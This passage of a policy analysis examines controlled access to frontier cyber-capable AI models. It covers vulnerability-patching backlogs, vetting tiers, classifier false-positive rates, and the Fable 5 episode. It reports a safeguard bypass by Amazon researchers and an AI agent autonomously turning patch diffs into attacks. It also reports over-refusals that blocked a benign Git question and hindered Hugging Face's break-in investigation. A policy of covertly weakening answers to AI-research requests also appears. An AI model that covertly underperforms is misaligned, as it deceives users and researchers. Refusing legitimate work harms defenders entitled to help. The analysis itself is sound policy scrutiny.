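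By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 flaws rated high or critical to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 severe flaws but not yet reported them, so more severe flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them than for maintainers to patch them. Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. The 90-day period was still in its early days, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Several had asked Anthropic to slow down. The first reason is the easiest to check, because it would no longer apply once the 90 days had passed.

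| All severities | 22 May | September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,550 | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to Anthropic's dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

The May totals for reports and patches are the dashboard figures recorded in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The September column comes from Garrity, and its number of reports is calculated from his breakdown of the ledger. The November totals, except for the fixes in the ledger, come from the latest dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

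Even if all 421 patches in the September column fixed flaws that maintainers had known about since May, and the 247 findings Anthropic had by then withdrawn or marked as duplicates also came from that group, 928 of the 1,596 May reports would still be unresolved after more than 90 days. Unannounced patches could reduce that number, but "we're still early" no longer explains most of the unresolved reports.

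Anthropic also said in May that a severe flaw took two weeks on average to patch. That average presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers had already patched. If so, it leaves out the slow cases and understates how long patching takes.

Between 22 May and 2 November, the queue of reported but unpatched flaws grew from 1,499 to 4,458. The number of reported flaws rose by 3,491, while the number of patches rose by 532, or just over three a day. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the queue, although they will reject some reports and decide that other flaws aren't worth fixing.

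### Where the flaws wait

Somebody has to check each suspected flaw before it reaches a maintainer. In June, Garrity (2026) estimated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its suspected flaws at its rate so far. On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws.

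Reporting the findings was also an obstacle. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings but had passed only 1,862 to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many others. A confirmed flaw that its maintainer doesn't know about is no safer than an undiscovered one, and somebody else may find it. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have repeatedly seen a second researcher independently find a flaw that AI tools had already identified, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). They have decided to release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

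Anthropic responded by letting maintainers check the findings themselves. Its OSS Scanner, launched on 8 October, scans a project for free and emails the results without human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a trial in which testers examined 97 severe findings. All but one were genuine, though 11 duplicated known issues or other findings. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, was pleased with the reports. He especially liked those that came with a working exploit, because an engineer could verify them at once.

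The first results for the data-transfer tool curl were worse. The project joined in late October and got its first reports on 5 November, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. By the next day, the team had assessed 34 reports. It rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Curl has an experienced security team that can get through 34 reports in a day or two. Anthropic says the scanner is for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws and have time for more, which rules out the projects with the worst backlogs.

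Duplicate reports added to the burden on maintainers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell between October and November because many of the findings Anthropic had reported turned out to duplicate others. Some maintainers must therefore have been told about the same flaw twice.

### The ledger and the dashboard

The ledger lists far fewer fixes than the dashboard, and the gap widened between September and November. A delay in publication doesn't seem to explain this. Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, so that users have time to install it, and a finding might stay unmarked in the ledger until then. But nearly all the 421 patches of September should have passed that point by 2 November, and the ledger had gained only 15 fixes. Either Anthropic had not updated the ledger or it was using different criteria without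 explaining them.

Garrity (2026), in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, concluded from the 15 patches recorded in the ledger that fixes had stalled. According to the dashboard, maintainers patched 208 flaws in the same period, so they were still fixing flaws, although they were falling behind. Outsiders can check only the lower figure finding by finding, so Anthropic could help its reputation by publishing the list behind the higher one.

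### Repairs that neither total includes

Both totals cover only open-source software. Most of Glasswing's partners sell or run their own products, and a company that finds a flaw in its own code can fix it without reporting it to anyone or waiting for a volunteer. This is the best answer to criticism based on the low patching figures. Mozilla's 271 repairs in a single version of Firefox outnumber all the fixes in the ledger, and Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) notes that Mozilla found those flaws before it released that version.

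Anthropic's roughly 50 partners reported finding more than 10,000 severe flaws in the first month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe. Palo Alto Networks released five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle began issuing its main security updates monthly instead of quarterly. According to Hackaday, Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, including nearly 1,100 that month. Its 2025 average was about 100 a month.

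These figures suggest that large companies did use the time, but they don't show how much of the work depended on Mythos Preview. Microsoft has other AI tools, and nobody has published a breakdown by tool. Anthropic also hasn't said how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws have patches.

One comparison in the May update suggests that restricted access was not essential. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model weaker than Mythos Preview. In about two months, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws found with Mythos Preview. The customers' flaws may have been easier, but Anthropic attributes much of the difference to who owns the code, which seems right. The customers had engineers to fix their own code, while the reports on open-source flaws went to volunteers.

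### Installation and what attackers do with patches

The dashboard counts a flaw as "patched upstream" once the software's maintainer has released a fix, but Anthropic warns that users may not have installed it. Many devices can therefore remain vulnerable. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that encrypts connections on billions of devices, that would let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The maintainers patched it, but nobody knows how many devices have the new version, and a router or a door lock may never get it.

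Administrators have reasons to delay installing patches. Microsoft's security update for April 2026 could send some servers into a loop of restarts, and a hospital would be rash to install such an update everywhere without testing it. Waiting is dangerous too, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't updated. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported in November that Google's researchers had found at least one operation in which an AI agent did this and launched the attack with no human involved. It also reported that Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install patches written by AI before its engineers have finished testing them.

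A head start does not guarantee that a defender looks in the right place. Broadcom had been a Glasswing partner since April. By early September, a group with suspected links to China was exploiting a flaw in VMware vCenter, a Broadcom product that companies use to manage their servers. Broadcom released a fix more than two months later. The attackers found the flaw first, though Broadcom may never have scanned that part of the product with Mythos Preview.

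We can't tell from the available counts whether any of this has reduced the number of successful attacks. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 of the year's published flaws to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. Across all software, about 95,000 new flaws entered the main public catalogue in 2026, and only around 200 were on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack. In August, Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that far more flaws were being published but the number exploited was not growing from year to year, which he took as a sign of hype.

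A low number of attacks on the flaws that Anthropic found could mean that defenders fixed them in time or that attackers were never interested in them. A better test would compare the number of later attacks on products that partners scanned early with the number on similar products they scanned late. Partners have the dates needed for this comparison but have not published them.

### GPT-6 Astra

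OpenAI combined two kinds of staging when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level for hacking ability in its safety rules. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the release began two days later.

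OpenAI left very little time between releases to different groups of users. Selected organisations got Astra on 3 September, and OpenAI planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users and to programmers "over the coming days". A few days is enough to notice a crash or an obvious failure, but hardly enough for a maintainer to write a patch. OpenAI had used the 27 days before the release largely to secure its own work on the model. This may well have been necessary after the break-in at Hugging Face, but it did not repair anyone else's software.

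The stages by capability were meant to provide more of the protection. The version for general use refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the company plans to extend access and loosen the safeguards for defenders through a programme called Daybreak. Most people can therefore use the model for writing and programming without waiting for the world's software to become safer, and OpenAI can widen access to the dangerous abilities one organisation at a time. This protection depends on whether the refusals work and whether OpenAI admits the right people. OpenAI gave no date or measurable condition for the later stages.

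### What should end a stage

A stage that ends on a fixed date gives defenders a reason to hurry and lets everyone plan. But the date can arrive before the work is done, and a developer that sets its own deadline can ignore it. Anthropic's disclosure policy has a 90-day limit, with a 14-day extension and a broader exception for unusual circumstances. Garrity found in June that ten findings were still secret after passing the limit, with 168 more due to pass it within a month. Reports from OSS Scanner have no 90-day limit unless Anthropic later validates them. This is easier on volunteers, but it removes the pressure a deadline is meant to create.

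A developer might instead withhold its model until a rival releases something comparable, since a public substitute reduces the added risk of releasing its own. But the least careful company then sets the date for everyone, and defenders get no warning. OpenAI did not follow this rule strictly in 2019, since it waited more than two months after OpenGPT-2 came out to release the full GPT-2. When a rival releases a comparable model, it seems better to give every remaining defender access at once than to drop the restriction altogether.

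Tying release to a condition serves the purpose of the delay better, provided the developer picks the right condition. Anthropic's condition for ending the Glasswing window was better safeguards. Unfinished patches matter less if those safeguards hold, but if they fail, attackers can use the model on unpatched software. The developer also decides alone when its safeguards are good enough.

A condition about patches would test premise 4 directly, but it is easy to write one that can never come true. Suppose that a developer promises to wait until maintainers have patched 80% of the flaws reported to them. With reports and patches continuing at the rates of May to November, the share patched after *x* further periods of that length would be

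(629 + 532*x*) / (5,087 + 3,491*x*).

The share starts at 12% and rises toward a limit of about 15% (532/3,491), no matter how long the developer waits. The developer could raise it by reporting fewer flaws, which no one wants.

The remedy is to decide in advance which flaws will count. A developer could promise, for example, to end the stage once maintainers have released tested patches for 80% of the severe flaws reported to them in the first 30 days, and half of users have installed those patches, where installations can be counted. Someone other than the developer should do the counting. There should also be a deadline, perhaps six months away, by which the developer has to release the model or publish its reasons for continuing the stage. Without a deadline, a few overworked volunteers could hold up the release indefinitely, and the companies with early access would have little reason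 to help them. These figures are only illustrations, but a developer would be much easier to hold to a rule like this if it announced the rule beforehand.

### Defenders outside the programmes

Glasswing's first partners were mostly large American companies. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* lists schools, hospitals and utilities in the United States and elsewhere among those left out, and notes that many run old systems that have no patches. European governments also had little access and asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. Anthropic only partly controlled who got access, since the White House was reportedly resisting its plan to add another 70 organisations. The June expansion went well beyond that number, but even 200 organisations are few compared with the 680 open-source projects in which Anthropic had reported flaws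 by November.

Exclusion affects these groups differently. A skilled maintainer without the model loses the chance to use it on code she knows better than anyone. With access, she could ask follow-up questions and test a repair straight away, whereas an emailed report leaves her to start from the beginning. Stenberg was offered access but never received it. A hospital with two IT staff would gain little from access to Mythos Preview, because it doesn't write the software it depends on. It needs its suppliers to fix their products and then someone to install the fixes.

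That second group may even have more work because of the programmes that excluded it. An IT department that dealt with about 100 Microsoft fixes a month in 2025 now faces ten times as many. Small departments have also relied on the US government's National Vulnerability Database for help deciding which fixes to install first. In spring 2026 the agency that runs it announced that it could no longer analyse every new flaw in detail, and would give priority to flaws that attackers were already using or that affected federal systems or critical software. Just Security predicts that many organisations will give up and move to cloud services run by a few large companies, which have early access to the strongest models.

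Anthropic added to its earlier funding in August, announcing a fund of $35 million in credits for open-source security (TNW, 2026). The credits are meant to pay for patching, for automating the work and for designs that rule out whole classes of attack. Automation could speed up a project that has someone to review the results, but the credits don't cover the salary of the person who still has to approve every patch.

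## How controlled access is run and where it fails

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Public safety therefore depended on premise 5, that the access limits hold. Anthropic and OpenAI enforce their limits by choosing who may apply, checking identity and purpose, classifying each request, refusing risky requests or passing them to a weaker model, keeping records, and cutting off users who break the rules.

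### Choosing and checking users

Anthropic picked Glasswing's first partners itself, but security professionals can now apply for looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three tiers the company has offered since October.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
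| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individual applicants show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, a firm that tests clients' defences also needs a credential in its own name, such as a professional accreditation or recent credit for finding a published flaw. A firm without one can show that it registered at least a year ago, employs two certified testers, advertises its services and has done recent work for a client. Individuals can get only Defense Access, which rules out a gifted teenager working alone, but a patient state agency could probably set up a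 front company that meets the conditions for Red Team Access.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added tiers for people willing to provide more proof that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has a Blue and a Red tier. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check and sign in with a physical security key, so a stolen password is not enough to use someone else's approval. Anthropic limits the same danger by requiring organisations to replace their access keys at least every seven days.

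An applicant's purpose is harder to check than their identity, because an ID card doesn't show how they will use the model. OpenAI relies partly on contract terms, under which organisations may use the programme only for authorised, defensive work by their own staff, may not share their credentials, and must cover OpenAI's costs if somebody sues over a violation. These terms give a bank good reason to be careful, but they are less likely to deter a criminal front company, which has little to lose from a lawsuit.

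The risk of a leak also grows with the number of members. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use its access, and these events are independent. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With 200, roughly Glasswing's size after the June expansion, the chance is about 87%.

Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, but gives no details of who they were or what they did. Anthropic did not mention this in its May update on Glasswing. The claim is plausible, because vetting a partner does not vet everyone who works on the same systems, but it is unconfirmed. Unauthorised access of this kind is easier to contain than stolen weights, because the provider can close the account.

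Anthropic deliberately allows some sharing of access. An approved security firm can apply to use Claude for its customers, provided that the customers receive only finished work and never prompt the model or see its raw output. This arrangement would suit a hospital with two IT staff better than having its own account.

### Sorting requests

After admitting a user, the provider still has to decide which requests to answer. Anthropic uses *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that read a conversation and flag dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* separates prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, from dual uses that defenders also need, such as exploiting a flaw. The classifiers block both by default, and the Cyber Verification Program unblocks only the dual uses.

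A classifier can miss a malicious request or flag a legitimate one. When malicious requests are rare, nearly all the flags can be mistakes. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifier catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. Ten million requests would include 1,000 malicious ones, of which the classifier would catch 990. It would also flag 99,990 legitimate ones, so about 99 of every 100 flagged requests would be legitimate.

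The provider can make the classifier stricter or more lenient, but reducing one type of error increases the other. The table adds two hypothetical settings for the same ten million requests.

| Setting | Malicious requests missed | Legitimate requests flagged | Share of flags that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 50 | 9,999 | 91.3% |
| Original: catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 10 | 99,990 | 99.0% |
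| Strict: catches 99.9%, wrongly flags 5% | 1 | 499,950 | 99.8% |

Moving from the original setting to the strict one stops nine more malicious requests and blocks about 400,000 more legitimate ones, or some 44,000 for each malicious request stopped. To choose sensibly between the settings, a provider needs some estimate of the harm those nine requests would have done. Blocking that many legitimate requests would be well worth it to prevent hospital shutdowns, but not to prevent the defacement of a few websites.

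In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says its classifiers deliberately block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. According to Fortune (2026), early data showed that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran entirely on Fable's own answers, so up to 1 session in 20 set off a safeguard. If 1 session in 20 were interrupted and 1 in 10,000 were malicious, at least 499 of every 500 interrupted sessions would be legitimate.

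Some wrongly blocked requests are hard to explain even as caution. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Anthropic's programming tool in April about new configuration options in Git, a program that tracks changes to code, and having the request blocked as a possible violation of the company's usage policy. Providers can reduce such errors without simply becoming more lenient. Anthropic later worked with outside experts to rewrite the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier so that they described harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier to allow more of those uses.

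The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the user gets instead. Fable 5 passes a flagged request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that is also open to the public. A legitimate user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, while an attacker gets only help that was already available. OpenAI also sends some flagged requests to a fallback model, but other requests end in a refusal or an error message, even for approved users.

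### Keeping records and revoking access

A classifier that catches 99% of malicious requests will not by itself stop a patient attacker. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the attacker would have an even chance of success within 69 attempts. A provider that closed the account after five flags would reduce the chance to about 5%. To do this, it needs records that connect the attempts and identity checks that prevent the attacker from opening another account.

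Under the same rule, the provider would soon ban its busiest legitimate users, because someone who made 1,000 harmless requests would collect about ten false flags. A person or another system has to review the pattern of requests before the provider closes an account.

Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days. The company says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this creates real difficulties with customers but allows it to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards. Commey counts the exposure of prompts and answers to the provider among the drawbacks of controlled access. The harm can be serious for security teams, because their prompts may describe unrepaired holes in their own networks. Anthropic exempts some organisations and plans to let others store the records in cloud systems they control.

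Both companies can withdraw access at their sole discretion, although Anthropic ties this to activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's terms let it suspend an organisation without a refund, so a mistake can be costly for the user. OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised, but the users had to apply again with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a failed verification or give details about the checks behind it. Anthropic says it expects to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake. It offers an appeal form, but the appeals go back to Anthropic.

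### The Fable 5 case

The release of Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 tested most of these steps within a month. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to trusted Glasswing partners. When a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry was flagged, Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user saw a notice.

Anthropic treated requests differently if they seemed to be about developing frontier AI models, for example about designing AI chips or systems for training models. Fable 5 would still answer them, but less well than it could. The safeguards would weaken its answers by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal calculations or adjusting its parameters slightly. Anthropic disclosed the policy in the model's system card but did not intend to tell users when it applied to them. Fortune (2026) reported that the company estimated the policy would affect about 0.03%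 of traffic.

The Stimson Center's essay *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes the hidden restriction as a measure against distillation. This appears to be a mistake, because the system card passage quoted by Willison (2026) lists distillation attempts among the things Anthropic handled visibly. Both kinds of restriction make it harder to use Claude to build a competitor, but a user whom Anthropic suspected of distillation would have known they were being restricted.

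AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Critics worried that the limits would obstruct academic research. Jeremy Howard, who had warned about GPT-2 in 2019, proposed the reverse policy. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that to slow AI that improves itself, the company with the best model should let everyone else have it but agree not to use it for frontier development.

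Anthropic told Fortune on 10 June that it would make the restriction visible, and it revised the system card the next day. From then on, flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they did for cybersecurity. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust. A hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false alarms. Anthropic called its choice of the hidden safeguard the wrong trade-off and apologised.

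The explanation is coherent, but it leaves out the harm to everyone else. If a provider may secretly weaken some answers, a user who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model is bad at the task or the provider has interfered. This would have most affected researchers measuring how well Fable 5 could do AI research, because the restriction applied to exactly that work. The restriction affected only 3 requests in 10,000, but that does not help much because nobody knows which ones.

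On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department used its export-control powers, Kahn (2026) reported, and the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including foreign employees of Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its other models stayed available.

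Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later linked the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. The Stimson Center says Amazon alerted senior White House officials on 12 June, whereas Anthropic says only that the government became aware of the report.

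Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. If these results are right, this bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, but it named the models, and Amazon and the government had the report and could repeat the tests.

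The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nearly three weeks after it became unavailable. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which makes the original order look harder to justify.

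Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). That is vague enough to cover motives other than security, and the Stimson Center raises the possibility of a political one. In March the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company and the administration had clashed publicly over military use of Claude. But the complaint began with a report from one of Anthropic's business partners, and the administration restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the same month, so the timing alone doesn't settle whether the motive was political.

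Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's bypass would score very low on the first. The scale resembles the scores security experts already give software flaws, and it could have helped here. But Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and companies that sell access to AI models should not be the only ones deciding which failures count as severe.

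Premise 5 is false if it means that nobody can get past the safeguards, and Anthropic does not claim otherwise. Before the launch, outside and internal testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 without finding a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic still expects someone to find one eventually. It claims only that its safeguards make serious bypasses take a lot of effort, and that monitoring lets it detect and stop them quickly. The June events do not contradict this weaker claim, but they show that a government may not accept it.

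### Hugging Face's refused requests

A month later, the safeguards of commercial models hindered a defender. Claude Opus and Fable refused to help with much of Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in, as Fortune (2026) also reported, because the staff had to submit many real attack commands and pieces of exploit code.

The base-rate problem is especially difficult here because a record of an attack contains the same commands as an attack, so a classifier that reads only the text has little basis for telling them apart. The difference lies in who is asking and why. A provider cannot rely on the stated reason alone, because an attacker can also claim to be investigating a break-in.

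Vetting is supposed to solve this, but it takes time. In July, Anthropic's programme covered only Opus and Sonnet models and aimed to answer applications within two business days. Most of the attack on Hugging Face took place over one weekend. Defense Access now covers this kind of investigation and includes Mythos models, but a company that applies after discovering a break-in may still spend the first two days waiting for approval.

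Hugging Face's staff ran their substitute, GLM-5.2, on the company's own servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) notes that this also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys it referred to, from leaving the company. SC Media quotes the company advising other defenders to have a capable model of their own vetted and ready before an incident.

The refusals do not seem to have prolonged the attack. OpenAI says Hugging Face had already stopped the activity and started containing the damage by the time the two companies were in touch. A smaller organisation without the hardware or skill to run its own model might have fared worse. Refusals did not hinder the attackers, because OpenAI had weakened their safeguards for its test.

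### Governments and foreign users

The US government began to take a formal role in access shortly before Fable 5 appeared. On 2 June the administration issued an executive order on advanced AI. According to the Stimson Center, the order created a clearinghouse to coordinate federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release. Anthropic mentions the clearinghouse as a place to share information about software vulnerabilities. Ten days after the order, the government removed Fable 5 from the market using export controls, a separate power that it could use without notice and, in this case, without a detailed explanation.

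Anthropic complied but objected to the process. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. After the controls ended, it promised designated agencies earlier access to its models and safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for their own tests. Government reviewers now take part in every decision about Specialized Access. A European company that tests power grids may therefore need an American agency's cooperation to use the model fully on European equipment.

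Foreign users are in a weak position under any such arrangement. The June order stopped an engineer in Berlin from using a product she had paid for, and neither she nor her government had a say in it. The Stimson Center expects some countries to respond by choosing Chinese models. Just Security lists other options for America's allies, such as building their own frontier models or negotiating guaranteed access. Building a frontier model is very expensive, and a guarantee depends on the government that gives it keeping its word.

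Better identity checks could make this dependence worse. In June, Anthropic had to switch the models off for Americans too, and the disruption at home gave the government a reason to end the order. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says companies now need to consider controls that establish users' nationality. Once providers have such controls, a government can exclude foreigners with much less disruption to its own citizens and businesses.

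### The concentration of power

The main objection in the Stimson Center's essay is that access limits concentrate control over AI in a few companies and US agencies. These companies and agencies decide who can use the strongest models and what answers people get, and less scrupulous companies could later use the same methods for worse ends. The essay also argues that restricting access takes attention and money away from making computer systems harder to attack.

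The second complaint is weaker. The Stimson Center supports it by citing a proposed $700 million cut to the US agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity. But the administration could both restrict models and fund the agency properly, and nothing in the essay shows that one decision led to the other.

The complaint about power is harder to dismiss, and Fable 5's hidden restriction is good evidence for it. Anthropic limited work on competing AI models with the same kind of mechanism that protects people from hacking. It may have sincerely believed that some competitors would be reckless, but outsiders could not tell that concern from commercial self-interest. Without the system card, they might not have known about the restriction.

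The best reply is that limits on access do not have to leave the decisions with whoever imposes them now. A law could set the criteria, as Shevlane suggested, and someone outside the company could hear appeals. Dropping the limits would also leave AI developers with power, since they would still choose what to build and what to keep for themselves. Even the Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Its objection therefore counts mainly against the strong conclusion, that the developer alone may decide for as long as it likes, and is compatible with the weak one.

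But the reply describes a system that does not exist yet, and handing control to a government would not be enough to create it. In June, one department shut down a product used by hundreds of millions of people with a letter that gave no specific reasons. A fairer system would require whoever restricts access, company or government, to give reasons, set an end date and answer to an independent reviewer who can reverse the decision. The companies could start without waiting for a law by publishing how many applicants they reject and from which countries, how often their classifiers block approved users, and how many of these rejections and blocks they later reverse.

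## What a lab gains and loses by withholding a model

A developer could publish full figures on whom it turns away and still have a financial reason to turn people away. This affects premise 6, which concerns whether the developer is a trustworthy judge. How much weight its judgement deserves depends partly on what it gains by calling a model dangerous and what it loses by withholding it.

### What withholding can earn

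Publicity is the easiest gain to see. Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, made a similar but friendlier point in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026). He thought working closely with big companies on a new danger would impress their heads of security, the kind of customers Anthropic wants.

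High prices for a few customers mattered much less. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, roughly five times as much as Opus by early estimates. But Anthropic's sales in April were running at $30 billion a year, or about $82 million a day, so the $100 million in credits it promised participants was little more than a day's sales. Each of about 50 organisations would have had to spend $60 million a year on the model to increase Anthropic's sales by 10%.

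Anthropic may also have lacked the chips to offer the model widely. Richard Whaling of Charlemagne Labs, a cybersecurity start-up, thought this was likely, though he shared Anthropic's worries about misuse. Anthropic's later purchases make his guess more plausible. Between May and October it agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceXAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. But a shortage alone doesn't explain why Anthropic would restrict customers to cybersecurity work, since a company that is only short of chips can raise its price until demand matches supply. A shortage does mean that the company loses little revenue by withholding the model, because it could not have served many more customers anyway.

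Restricting access also makes distillation harder, since a developer can watch 50 known customers more closely than millions of strangers. Commey adds that controlled access protects the provider's subscription revenue, keeps users dependent on it and gives it data on how they use the model. The provider gets these benefits even if the restriction gives defenders no useful time. But most of them come from hosting a model rather than withholding it, and Anthropic kept them when it sold Fable 5 to the public.

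A developer that is the first to warn governments can also influence the rules that follow. According to The Decoder, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told the US Congress in June 2019 that the staged release of GPT-2 was a prototype for responsible norms. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, which briefed US officials about Mythos weeks before announcing it. But this influence is unreliable. Two months after the announcement, the US government ordered restrictions that took Fable 5 off the market.

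The gain that arouses the most suspicion is better standing with investors. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion on 28 May. On 1 June, with Mythos Preview still closed to the public, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed to sell shares. One of Schneier's readers found the timing "interestingly coincidental". The timing is consistent with Anthropic using danger to attract investors, but also with its sales growing very fast for other reasons.

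### What withholding costs

A lab that withholds a model mainly risks losing revenue and falling behind the frontier. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, and that a steady series of overlapping releases is part of staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). The company released a new version of Opus ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September calling for the industry to slow down.

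This cost is likely to rise. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that Anthropic's customers pay for what they use, while many of its computing costs are fixed. The SpaceXAI agreements alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December. Withholding a model loses few sales when chips are scarce, but it is more expensive when the company has already committed to pay for the chips, unless it can use them for other models or for training.

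Meanwhile, rivals keep releasing their models. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not keep its models safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said such promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The essay's author notes that Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it, but admits that the dates don't prove that money was the reason.

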